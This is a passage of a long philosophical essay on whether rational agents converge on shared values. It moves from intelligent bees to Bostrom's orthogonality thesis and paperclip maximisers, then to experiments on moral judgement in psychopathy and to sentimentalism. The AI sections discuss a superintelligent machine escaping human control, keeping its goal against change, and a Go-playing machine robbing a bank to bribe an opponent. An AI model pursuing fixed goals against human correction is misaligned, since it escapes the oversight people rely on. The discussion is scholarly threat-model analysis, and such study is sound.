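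The main difficulty is deciding what determines the meaning of the bees' word that Darwin translates as "duty". If its meaning depends on what the bees apply it to, it differs in meaning from "duty". But Darwin had a good reason for his translation, since his bees would feel that they ought to do what the word describes and would be miserable when they failed. If the word's role in guiding action and blame determines its meaning, then the bees are talking about duty and they contradict us.

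Robbie Williams defends a version of this second view. He thinks we should interpret people as being as rational as possible, even if many of their beliefs are then false. In his example, Sally blames people directly for whatever she judges "wrong". She considers many cases, discusses them with people she trusts, and concludes that acts are wrong when they fail to maximise pleasure. Williams says that she means what we mean by "wrong", and that she is mistaken if utilitarianism is false. Suzy also blames people for what she calls "wrong", but she applies the word directly to any failure to maximise pleasure, without relying on a theory. It is indeterminate whether she means what we mean by it.

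Dogramaci doubts that many people are like Sally. People who condemn gay sex, for example, have seldom worked out a theory first. He also questions whether Sally's false theory could be as reasonable as Williams supposes. If Williams is right, however, whether a bee contradicts us may vary from one bee to another. A worker who kills on impulse and calls it her duty resembles Suzy. A moralist who has considered Sidgwick's milder alternatives, discussed them with her sisters and rejected them is more like Sally, and she does contradict us.

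Humans and bees could still be in conflict even if their beliefs didn't contradict each other. Imagine a beekeeper who reaches into the hive to rescue a drone and finds an intelligent worker in the way. He says that killing the drone is wrong, she says in her own language that it is a duty, and both statements are true. They still can't both get what they want, and Dogramaci accepts that people can disagree about what to do even when their beliefs are consistent. Street could agree that the beekeeper has reason to save the drone but would add that the worker may have reason to kill it. Dogramaci, speaking English, could deny that the worker has any reason to do so. Neither answer would help the beekeeper persuade her to move.

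## A machine whose only goal is paperclips

Intelligent bees would at least care about food, danger and the next generation, because evolution probably wouldn't have produced them otherwise. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) points out that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. It might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser has become the standard example. Bostrom thinks such goals sound impossible partly because we have met only human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical.

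Bostrom's general claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from a graph with intelligence and goals on perpendicular axes, where almost every point stands for a possible agent. "More or less" allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. An online version of *General purpose intelligence* adds the example of a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. In that paper, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. He doesn't try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely over time.

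In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that if someone could work out how to achieve a goal, then some possible agent pursues that goal. The strong form adds that this agent needs no special complication or defect. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no trouble thinking about how to make more. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could think about it just as well. The strong form would be false if such an agent had to be a little stupid to avoid noticing that its goal was pointless.

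Neither form of the thesis is a claim about how likely such agents are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an online forum post, argues that the word "orthogonality" encourages people to think that all combinations of intelligence and goals are about equally likely, when the usual arguments show at most that few are impossible. Bostrom warns that the thesis doesn't imply that we can easily give a machine any goal we like.

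### From a prediction to a goal

The main argument for the thesis describes how to build the machine. Suppose a computer can predict how many paperclips will result from each action it might take. That is a factual question, and someone who hated paperclips could answer it too. The computer is then connected to a factory so that it carries out whichever action it predicts will produce the most paperclips. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that we get a paperclip-seeking agent by "hooking up that answer to motor output".

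Suppose the factory has a worn press. If the machine keeps using it, it will make 1,000 paperclips today. If it stops to repair the press, it has an 80 per cent chance of making 1,500 and a 20 per cent chance of making none, so the expected number is 0.8 × 1,500 = 1,200. The machine repairs the press because 1,200 is more than 1,000. An engineer could change one instruction so that the machine chose the action with the lower expected number. It would then keep using the worn press, although its predictions would be the same. Better predictions would help either version of the machine pursue its goal, but they would not change the goal.

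The machine also wouldn't need curiosity to do science. It could study electromagnetism because it predicted that better motors would make more paperclips.

The argument assumes that a computer could predict the real world well enough. Yudkowsky points to mathematical descriptions of agents that can have any goal but would need enormous computing power. He sees no reason why engineers could design a practical version that promotes happiness but not one that makes paperclips, though this doesn't prove that they could design either.

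Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The machine is therefore rational in the thin sense. Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, because the man could be highly intelligent either way. He thinks that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a machine could plan superbly and lack the ability to grasp them. Yudkowsky adds that refusing to call the machine intelligent because its goal is unreasonable wouldn't change what it can do.

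If the argument works, it refutes the convergence claim for agents who are rational only in the thin sense. It less clearly gives a counterexample to Kant. Yudkowsky describes the machine as built "entirely out of is-questions". The machine never considers whether paperclips are good or whether making them is justified, so it doesn't disagree with humans about the value of human life, and we couldn't learn from its behaviour that paperclips matter as much as people do. This also makes it rather like Quinn's man who turns on every radio he sees. Korsgaard's argument doesn't apply to the machine, because it never asks whether it has a reason to do anything. It would challenge a Kantian only if it asked what it should do and still answered "make paperclips".

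### Whether the machine would reconsider

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, expect a truly intelligent machine to question its goal. They criticise an argument that AI could destroy humanity, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would escape human control. In their view, the premise concerns general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities and more, while the thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence. They argue that a person brought up to count grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up, so a machine that far surpassed people in virtually every mental ability should be able to do the same. They accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but say that extending it to general intelligence would require substantial new arguments.

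The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could reflect on its goal but would rarely change it. If it considered whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, it would still judge both by the number of paperclips they produce, and keeping its current goal will usually produce more. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he would expect people to die as a result.

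This explains why the machine wouldn't choose a new goal, but people don't always change their goals by choosing. A banker may read a novel and find that he no longer cares much about money, without asking whether the change would make him richer. Müller and Cannon could say that reflection works like this. But their evidence comes from people, and they themselves note that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. The banker presumably cared about other things all along. A machine with a single final goal has no other final goal to conflict with it, much as Gibbard's Caligula has hardly any desire that conflicts with his cruelty.

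The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, making paperclips had never been its final goal. It would have wanted to make them only until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he was defending. But the orthogonality thesis requires only one possible design that keeps its goal, and it is hard to see what would prevent an engineer from building a machine whose thoughts about ethics had no effect on the instruction that selects its actions.

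Müller and Cannon also imagine a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. They ask why it should be clever enough to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, yet never realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström says it could consider that idea and reject it as false, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. For this machine, he says, "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", and keeping a promise may not lead to more wins.

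That reply goes too far, because the machine can't decide what our word means. It could use "better" as we do, agree that keeping promises is better, and break them anyway. Häggström considers this possibility when he discusses moral realism. He thinks the machine would give up its goal if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them compelled an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds.

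The third condition is the hardest to believe, since a machine might predict everything people would say about right and wrong and remain unmoved. But Kant could do without this condition. He could say that the machine has a reason to keep its promises and is irrational to ignore it, as human liars are. Häggström's argument is about what the machine would do, so it doesn't refute Kant.

### Several places where reflection could end

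Even on Häggström's account, the machine might change its goal under pressure. He imagines a far more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the paperclip maximiser's code. It threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to make and look after 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts its goal. The maximiser agrees, because that way there will be more paperclips.

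Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) take this further in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. A machine surrounded by strong rivals might rewrite its goals so that others could trust its promises or believe its threats. If competition were fierce enough, all the survivors might end up with nearly the same goals. Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" differently from Yudkowsky. They reject the strong thesis, which for them means that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. Their weak thesis is that this is true in at least one environment. The machines would come to share goals because those goals helped them survive, much as selection produced cooperation among bees, whether or not the goals were worth having.

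Häggström also describes an intermediate picture, which he credits to Armstrong. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine that reflects on its final goal can end up with almost any goal. If the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, all such machines end up with the same one. But there might be several possible endpoints, and the one a machine reaches would depend on the goal it started with. For example, machines that began by wanting paperclips, staples or drawing pins might all come to want as much worked steel as possible, while machines that began with some concern for people might settle on a more consistent version of that concern.

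On this picture, reflection could correct many values and still leave two perfectly reflective agents with incompatible ones. That would refute the convergence claim, at least for that kind of reflection. Häggström doesn't estimate how many hollows there are, and they needn't include anything humans would like. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks it possible that only certain goals would survive reflection in powerful machines, and that goals friendly to humans might not be among them.

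### Whether knowledge and values can be separated

In the construction argument, prediction and choosing a goal are separate tasks. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) calls this separation "highly unrealistic". He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both served survival. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its reaction to the taste is both a dislike and a prediction that the berry may be poisonous. An animal also uses its values to judge which of the countless facts around it deserve attention.

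Heylighen thinks a machine with one fixed goal could not work out what to do without such guidance. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. In the real world, the number of options has no such limit. A machine that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to account for termites, rust, earthquakes and nesting birds, and for how its remedies affected one another, since replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but creates a risk of rust. He concludes that no physically possible computer could work out the best plan.

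The evolutionary part of this argument concerns how likely a paperclip maximiser is. It explains why animals have the values they do, but a machine needn't share their history. The computational part is meant to show that one is impossible, and it is a problem for a machine that always finds the best plan. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't require perfect planning. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they have good estimates of which positions lead to a win. Those estimates guide the program's attention, but the only value they serve is winning. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to pay attention to rust and ignore the colour of the factory walls.

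Heylighen could answer that the world is much less orderly than a chessboard, and that a machine with many human values would navigate it more easily. If so, wanting only paperclips would be a handicap and Yudkowsky's strong form is false, though the weak form could still be true. A machine might also study what people find relevant and use that knowledge to make paperclips.

Heylighen's argument is more persuasive about language models, which learn to predict human writing and, he says, absorb human values along with human knowledge. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes, and found that more capable models had more consistent preferences, which were also more similar from one model to another. This may not support the convergence claim, because developers train these models on much of the same text and reward them for many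 of the same kinds of answers. More capable models may be better at picking up the values that this material has in common, in which case they would agree even if intelligence did not itself lead to any particular values. A fairer test would be to train equally capable models on writings from communities with sharply opposed values, and see whether their preferences still grew closer as they improved.

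## What experiments on people with psychopathy have found

For more than two centuries, doctors have claimed that some people can predict everything others will say about right and wrong and still remain unmoved. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris traces the idea to the American physician Benjamin Rush, who wrote in 1786 about a man named Servin, a prodigy in science and art who had no appreciation of laws or moral norms. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described a sharply intelligent patient who took no interest in other people's tragedies or joys, and compared him to someone who is colour-blind. The patient could repeat the words others used about such things and say that he understood, but he had no way of realising that he didn't.

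The comparison matters because a colour-blind person is missing information. If people with psychopathy are missing information about morality, they don't fully understand what they are rejecting, so they are poor examples of people who reason faultlessly but have different values. If they understand morality as well as anyone and don't care about it, they are much more like Gibbard's Caligula. Many philosophers have assumed Cleckley was right. Sackris counts Michael Smith among them, because Smith held that psychopaths don't really make moral judgements, or at least not as other people do.

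### Who counts as a psychopath

Psychopathy is a clinical construct that combines callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct. Assessors in prisons and secure hospitals usually score it with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare based on Cleckley's description. Each of the 20 items is scored 0, 1 or 2. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, the usual threshold for psychopathy is 25 or 30 points out of 40. The items fall into four facets: interpersonal traits such as pathological lying, affective traits such as shallow emotion and lack of empathy, lifestyle traits such as irresponsibility, and antisocial behaviour. The example traits come from *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*.

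Two people can reach the same total with quite different traits. A man who scores 2 on fifteen items and 0 on the other five has 30 points, and those five could include callousness and lack of remorse. So an assessor could in principle classify him as psychopathic without finding him callous.

Researchers who study students or the general public use questionnaires instead. The Levenson scale, for example, asks people how much they agree with each of 26 statements. Most respondents would fall far below the clinical threshold. The results therefore show how moral judgement varies with mildly psychopathic traits, and may not hold for prisoners with very high scores. Prisoners may also have more to gain from giving respectable answers.

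The diagnosis is controversial. Hare's manual describes psychopathic offenders as unusually dangerous, resistant to treatment and impaired in moral reasoning. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues (2025), whose review Palo Alto University summarises, report that newer research casts doubt on all three claims. Checklist scores correlate at best moderately with later offending, and psychopathic prisoners seem to benefit from rehabilitation much as other prisoners do. Assessors also find it hard to score remorse and empathy reliably. In *Psychopathy*, a journal issue edited by Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan (2018), one contributor calls the concept elusive and another proposes rules for excluding people misclassified as psychopathic.

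The psychologist James Blair attributes psychopathy mainly to a poorly functioning amygdala, but brain scans haven't settled whether he is right. Sackris describes two pooled analyses of imaging studies that shared 16 studies but reached opposite conclusions about whether the amygdala is less active in psychopathy. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, reviewed research on another brain region that scientists had linked to the condition, and mostly found no relationship.

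### Moral rules and classroom rules

Blair gave Cleckley's idea a developmental explanation. When a child hits a playmate, the playmate cries, and most children find the crying unpleasant. After this has happened often enough, the thought of hitting somebody becomes unpleasant too. On Blair's theory, this is how children come to see that hitting is wrong and not just forbidden. A child who didn't respond to distress could still learn the rule against hitting, but would have no special reason to distinguish it from a rule about school uniform.

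Psychologists already had a way of testing whether people make this distinction. The moral/conventional task goes roughly as follows:

1. The experimenter describes a moral violation, such as one child hitting another, or a conventional one, such as a pupil talking in class without raising a hand.
2. The participant says whether the act was wrong and how serious it was.
3. The experimenter asks whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it.
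4. The participant explains why the act was wrong.

Most people, including children as young as three, say that pupils may speak freely if the teacher permits it, but that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said. They also consider moral violations more serious than breaches of convention, and cite the harm to explain why moral violations are wrong.

In 1995 Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic men and ten other men for comparison. They were patients in psychiatric hospitals, and *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that "Psychopathic Disorder" was also a legal category for such patients. Blair expected the psychopathic men to treat hitting like talking out of turn, as something a teacher could permit. Instead, they failed to distinguish the two kinds of violation because they treated the conventional rules as if no authority could suspend them. By that standard,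 talking without raising a hand would be wrong even if the teacher had said that nobody needed to raise one.

Blair suspected that the men were trying to make a good impression. A patient who hopes for release has a motive to say that every rule is absolute. If they were doing this, the men may have known which rules depend on authority and hidden it. But a man who couldn't tell which rules depend on authority might also call them all absolute to be safe. Blair's result fits both explanations, and a study of twenty men was unlikely to show which is right.

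### A test that makes exaggeration pointless

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that prisoners would gain nothing by condemning every act. They told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts were moral violations and half were conventional violations, and asked them to sort the acts into those two groups. Each conventional violation that a prisoner put in the moral group left one less place for a moral violation.

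The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. This is weaker than claiming that they do know, but it removes the main experimental support for Cleckley's comparison.

The philosopher Neil Levy objects that the new instructions made the task too easy. If a prisoner is sure that four of the eight acts merely break a convention, he can put the other four in the moral group without thinking about them. In *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), Levy points out that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the prisoners' answers, as we might expect if the cleverer ones had just noticed how other people use the word "moral". Although the total score made no difference, prisoners who scored higher on the affective facet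 did worse, as Blair's theory predicts, since it attributes the problem to a lack of empathy. But researchers who test several facets separately are more likely to find a relationship with one of them by chance.

Levy also doubts that sorting the acts correctly requires much moral understanding. Many descriptions remain true whatever an authority says. Hitting still hurts when a teacher permits it, for example. A prisoner who knew which acts hurt people, and that others call such acts immoral, could sort them correctly without thinking them wrong himself. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what psychopathic prisoners know about other people's standards than of what their own standards are.

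### Twenty-three studies with a small average effect

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Some of the studies used sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge so that his body stops a runaway trolley from killing five people. The others used tests based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. In these, participants decide, for instance, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and say which considerations matter most to their answer. Kohlberg ranked appeals to self-interest lowest and appeals to universal principles highest. The analysis did not include the moral/conventional task.

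The average correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral answers was 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). This is statistically significant but small, accounting for only about 2 per cent of the variation between people. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 54 of every 100 people in the more psychopathic half would also be in the half with less typical moral answers, compared with 50 if there were no correlation.

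Even this may be an overestimate. The average was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Individual results ranged from −0.41 to 0.67.

Marshall and colleagues found no significant difference between offenders and other groups. But going by the sample sizes they list, fewer than a tenth of the participants came from prisons or psychiatric hospitals, so they could easily have missed a difference. Two studies gave sacrificial dilemmas to prisoners or forensic patients assessed with Hare's checklist. The correlation was 0.02 in the study with 32 men and 0.33 in the one with 48. The average correlation mostly describes students and members of the public who filled in questionnaires, and gives little idea of how a man who scored 35 on the checklist would answer.

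The result also depends on which answers count as atypical. For the sacrificial dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice and counted a willingness to kill one person to save several as atypical. By that measure, a utilitarian philosopher who gave all her spare income to famine relief would get a high score.

### Two reasons for sacrificing one person

Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, explain that such scores can't separate different motives for the same choice. Someone may be willing to push the man off the bridge because she cares a great deal about the five people on the track, or because she has few qualms about killing. Both motives lead to the same answer because, in the standard dilemmas, saving more people always requires breaking the rule against harming someone. Saving more people also always requires acting, so a person who is simply reluctant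 to act will seem to respect the rule.

They solve this by varying the dilemmas. In one example, the participant is the director of a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. A drug would stop the virus from spreading, but its side effects would kill her. The virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one version and only causes severe stomach cramps in another. Two further versions reverse the roles of acting and doing nothing, so that the student will die unless the director lets her out of quarantine to go home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus.

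From the answers, researchers estimate three probabilities. *C* is the probability that the consequences decide a person's answer. If they don't, *N* is the probability that the moral norm decides it. If neither does, *I* is the probability that the person chooses to do nothing. The probability of giving the student the drug when the virus is deadly is

*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

When the virus causes only cramps, the consequences count against giving her the drug, so the first term disappears and the probability is (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

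Suppose two directors each have an *I* of 0.5. The first has a *C* of 0.5 and an *N* of 0.6, so she cares about both consequences and norms. When the virus is deadly, her probability of giving the drug is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The second has a *C* of 0.2 and an *N* of 0, so moral norms have no influence on him. His probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.6. They would look identical in an ordinary trolley experiment. But when the virus causes only cramps, her probability of giving the drug and killing the student falls to 0.1, while his falls to 0.4.

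People with more psychopathic traits seem to resemble the second director. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* reports a study of 443 people in which participants with more of these traits gave less weight to moral norms. If this is right, their willingness to sacrifice one person doesn't show unusual concern for the greater number. However, the evidence comes from questionnaires. Gawronski and Ng list students, military cadets, local volunteers and online workers among the people who have taken such tests, but no prisoners.

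These results don't tell us whether such people reject society's standards or are mistaken about them. *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments* addressed this question by distinguishing people's personal standards from their beliefs about what society considers right or wrong, and found that psychopathic traits went with differences in both. Some people with these traits may therefore misjudge what others condemn. But people who see little wrong with an act may assume that others feel the same, in which case their unusual personal standards would cause their mistake about society.

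### "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?"

A person can also say that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) looked for this gap in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* by asking participants whether the act proposed in each dilemma was acceptable and whether they would do it. In one dilemma, poisonous fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and the only way to save them is to divert the fumes into a room where one patient is asleep.

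The 102 participants, all French university students and 91 of them women, also filled in the Levenson scale. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice the one patient, but no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. The effect came from the part of the scale that measures emotional coldness and manipulation. Each extra ten points on that part multiplied the odds of choosing the sacrifice by about 1.5.

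This is weak evidence that judgement and choice are separate. For the total psychopathy score, the effect on choice only just reached statistical significance. A significant effect for one question but not for the other also doesn't prove that the two effects differ. The students were imagining what they would do, and nobody knows how many would really divert the fumes.

The pattern is less clear in offenders. *Rational, emotional, or both?* assessed offenders with Hare's checklist and asked them both to judge and to choose. Their total scores had no meaningful relationship with their answers. Their scores on the checklist's facets did, but in different directions, so the effects of a man's coldness and his impulsiveness, for instance, might cancel out in the total.

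Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010) titled their paper on the same subject *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. This was the study of 32 men with a correlation of almost zero. Marshall and colleagues report that its psychopathic offenders gave much the same judgements as other offenders and healthy volunteers, which supports the first half of the title, as far as a study of so few men can. The dilemmas didn't test whether anybody cared, so Cima and colleagues inferred the second half from what is generally known about how psychopathic people behave.

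### Feeling another person's distress

Many researchers have used tests of empathy to look for evidence of indifference. Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels because that person feels it. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, with or without sharing it. A torturer might use great cognitive empathy to find out what his victim fears most.

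Researchers measure both cognitive and affective empathy with questionnaires. One of the most common, the Basic Empathy Scale, has 11 items on affective empathy and 9 on cognitive empathy. Researchers can test cognitive empathy more directly by showing people photographs of faces and asking which emotion each one expresses. They can test affective empathy by recording bodily reactions.

In 1997 Blair and colleagues showed men pictures and measured changes in their skin's electrical conductivity, which sweating increases. According to Sackris, the pictures showed crying faces, threats such as a shark's open mouth, and ordinary objects such as a rolling pin. The psychopathic men reacted less than the other men to the crying faces but just as much to the threats, so they weren't generally unresponsive. Blair's theory predicts this result, but a weak reaction to a photograph of a stranger is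 quite different from indifference to a person in the same room.

A weak reaction also doesn't prove that someone is incapable of a stronger one. Suppose researchers showed the psychopathic men the crying faces again and told them to try to feel what those people were feeling. If the men then reacted as strongly as everyone else, it would seem that they could empathise but didn't normally do so, whereas a colour-blind man can't see red by trying harder.

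Studies of the general public usually find less affective empathy in people with more psychopathic traits. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, combined 14 studies of 5,328 people, none of them from patient groups, and found a correlation of −0.35. Nearly all of this evidence comes from self-reports, and they cite earlier research suggesting that self-reports reflect how much people want to empathise more than how well they can. The psychopathy and empathy scales may also overlap. People who say on one that others' troubles don't bother them will probably say so on the other, so the scores will be correlated even if those people are wrong about themselves.

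Campos, Pasion and colleagues drew on 477 records covering 142,692 people, most of whom were almost certainly not prisoners with a clinical assessment. People who scored higher on psychopathy fell 0.40 standard deviations below others on affective empathy and 0.22 below on cognitive empathy. The average person in the higher-scoring group had less affective empathy than about 66 per cent of the others, so the two groups overlap a great deal. Antisocial groups showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive empathy and only 0.11 lower on affective empathy. Poor understanding of other people may therefore be more closely related to antisocial behaviour in general than to psychopathy.

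Larsen and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in their 2025 review, which covered only people assessed with Hare's checklists. According to Palo Alto University, they found little evidence that psychopathic people have different capacities for empathy. They examined 66 studies of 5,711 people, which reported 1,672 separate results on empathy or on recognising emotions. About 89 per cent of these results showed no statistically significant effect. The proportion was higher in the larger studies, which were better able to detect a real difference.

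Counting results this way has a weakness, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. A study that compares 40 people who have high scores with 40 who have low ones has only about a 40 per cent chance of getting a significant result if the true gap is 0.40 standard deviations. If gaps of that size were typical, about 40 per cent of the results in such studies should be significant, but Larsen and colleagues counted only 11 per cent, or 182 results. If there were no differences at all, we would expect about 5 per cent, or 84 results, by chance. These figures are only a rough guide, since many of the results come from the same people and researchers tested many different things. They suggest that any gap among people assessed with the checklist is usually smaller than 0.40 standard deviations. Larsen and colleagues think that flexible methods of analysis account for many of the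 significant results.

Assessors using the checklist award points for a lack of empathy. If men with high scores do as well as others on tests of empathy, either the tests fail to detect something that assessors notice, or assessors are mistaking something else, such as the brutality of a man's crimes, for a lack of empathy. Both are possible. Some of the tests have doubtful or unknown validity, as Larsen and colleagues acknowledge, and a prisoner can fake concern more easily on a questionnaire than in a long interview.

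### Knowing, judging and caring

Cleckley's comparison combines three abilities that people could lose separately. A person might not know what others consider wrong, might know it without judging it wrong himself, or might judge it wrong and not care.

The evidence against a serious lack of knowledge is fairly good, and some of it comes from offenders. The prisoners who sorted moral from conventional violations did about equally well whatever their total psychopathy score, and those who did badly tended to be less intelligent. The differences in beliefs about society's standards come from questionnaires, and nothing suggests they are large enough to leave anyone unaware that other people condemn murder.

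It is much harder to find out what people themselves judge to be wrong. A prisoner who says that hitting is wrong may be stating his own view or repeating everybody else's. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that many researchers describe a puzzling split between normal moral knowledge and abnormally immoral behaviour, but a normal answer in an experiment may show only that the participant knows what to say.

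The best evidence of a real difference comes from asking people which considerations matter to them. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) asked 222 male prisoners how much they supported five kinds of moral concern, including preventing harm, fairness and respect for authority. Marshall and colleagues report that prisoners with higher psychopathy scores cared less about harm and fairness. When they combined this study with others, mostly of people outside prison, the correlation between psychopathy and concern about harm was −0.26. For loyalty to one's group it was −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Even the correlation for harm shows only a tendency to give harm less weight, and most people with psychopathic traits still give it some.

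The difference may be greater for particular kinds of harm. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, asked 40 students and other volunteers how acceptable it would be to say things such as "You better watch your back" to another person. Those with more psychopathic traits found it more acceptable to frighten people, with a correlation of 0.35, but their views about physical harm did not differ significantly. The sample was small, and the two sets of questions came from different tests. Cardinale and Marsh then wrote dilemmas that varied fear and physical harm separately, and again found that psychopathic traits mainly affected judgements about fear.

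They also quote a psychopathic sex offender who knew that his victims were frightened but said he didn't really understand it. "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant," he explained. If he was telling the truth, he is more like Cleckley's colour-blind patient than like Caligula. He could use the word "frightened" correctly, but he was wrong about what fear was like for the women or children he attacked. Better information might have changed his judgement, though perhaps not his behaviour. One interview can't show how common such a mistake is.

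Sackris has a more general reason to doubt that anyone could lose only the ability to judge right and wrong. He argues that people judge moral questions with the same general capacity they use for other questions, so damage to it should affect their other judgements too. But a person can misjudge one subject because he lacks something that judging it depends on. A colour-blind man can reason as well as anybody and still misjudge whether a tomato is ripe. Similarly, someone who didn't find fear unpleasant could misjudge whether it is wrong to threaten people, even if his moral faculty were undamaged or he had no special moral faculty.

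None of these experiments measures caring directly. Psychopathic people often lie, cheat and hurt others, and this is the usual evidence that they are indifferent to other people. But it is partly true by definition that they behave this way, because such conduct raises a person's score on the checklist. The behaviour can also have causes other than indifference. A man who hits someone in a bar and regrets it the next morning may care about not hurting people but have very little self-control. Impulsiveness and irresponsibility raise checklist scores as well as callousness, so many men with high scores are bad at pursuing their own aims, let alone anyone else's.

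Gibbard's Caligula wants as much suffering as possible, so he isn't indifferent to it, and he isn't impulsive. A man who feels little when he sees a stranger crying lacks one motive for helping, but that doesn't give him a motive for making the stranger cry. If he robs the stranger, he probably wants money, as most of us do.

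## Whether morality rests on empathy or on reason

In *The Mask of Sanity*, Cleckley describes Pete, a seventeen-year-old who refused to fetch some things from the shops for his mother, although she was ill and visibly in pain. *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (Bollard, 2013) discusses both Pete and Jerry, a fourteen-year-old autistic boy. On a family outing to a Mexican border town, Jerry walked ten miles back to the hotel without telling anyone, not realising that his family would worry. They searched for him frantically all day.

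Both boys seem uncaring, but Pete could see his mother was suffering, whereas Jerry didn't foresee that his family would suffer. Autism is a developmental condition that involves lasting difficulties with social communication, along with restricted or repetitive interests and behaviour. Many autistic people find others hard to read but care strongly about doing right. Philosophers have compared autistic people with people with psychopathy to find out whether morality depends on feeling for others or on reasoning about what to do.

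Hume thought morality depended on feeling. He used the word "sympathy" for something like what we now call empathy. When we see the signs of another person's passion, we form an idea of it, and the idea can become so lively that we feel the passion ourselves. Hume thought that we feel more for people close to us, but that we correct our judgements by taking a more general point of view. In his example, a man may love his faithful servant more than he loves Marcus Brutus, but he doesn't conclude that the servant has the more admirable character.

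Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), gave imagination a larger role. He argued that we can't sense what our brother feels on the rack, so we imagine ourselves in his place. We judge conduct by asking whether an impartial spectator could share the feelings behind it. Both men thought reason was important to morality, but neither thought it could produce moral approval by itself. Philosophers call this tradition sentimentalism. Its opponents are the rationalists, who follow Kant in tracing moral requirements to reason.

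### Nichols's two targets

The American philosopher Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that psychopathy counts against rationalism. He considered two rationalist claims, which Reichlin also distinguishes. Conceptual rationalism holds that, because of what moral words mean, anyone who is morally required to do something has a reason to do it. Michael Smith holds a version of this view. Empirical rationalism is the psychological claim that people reach moral judgements by using their rational capacities. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, Smith might be right about what people mean by "wrong" even if pity and disgust produced all their judgements about what is wrong.

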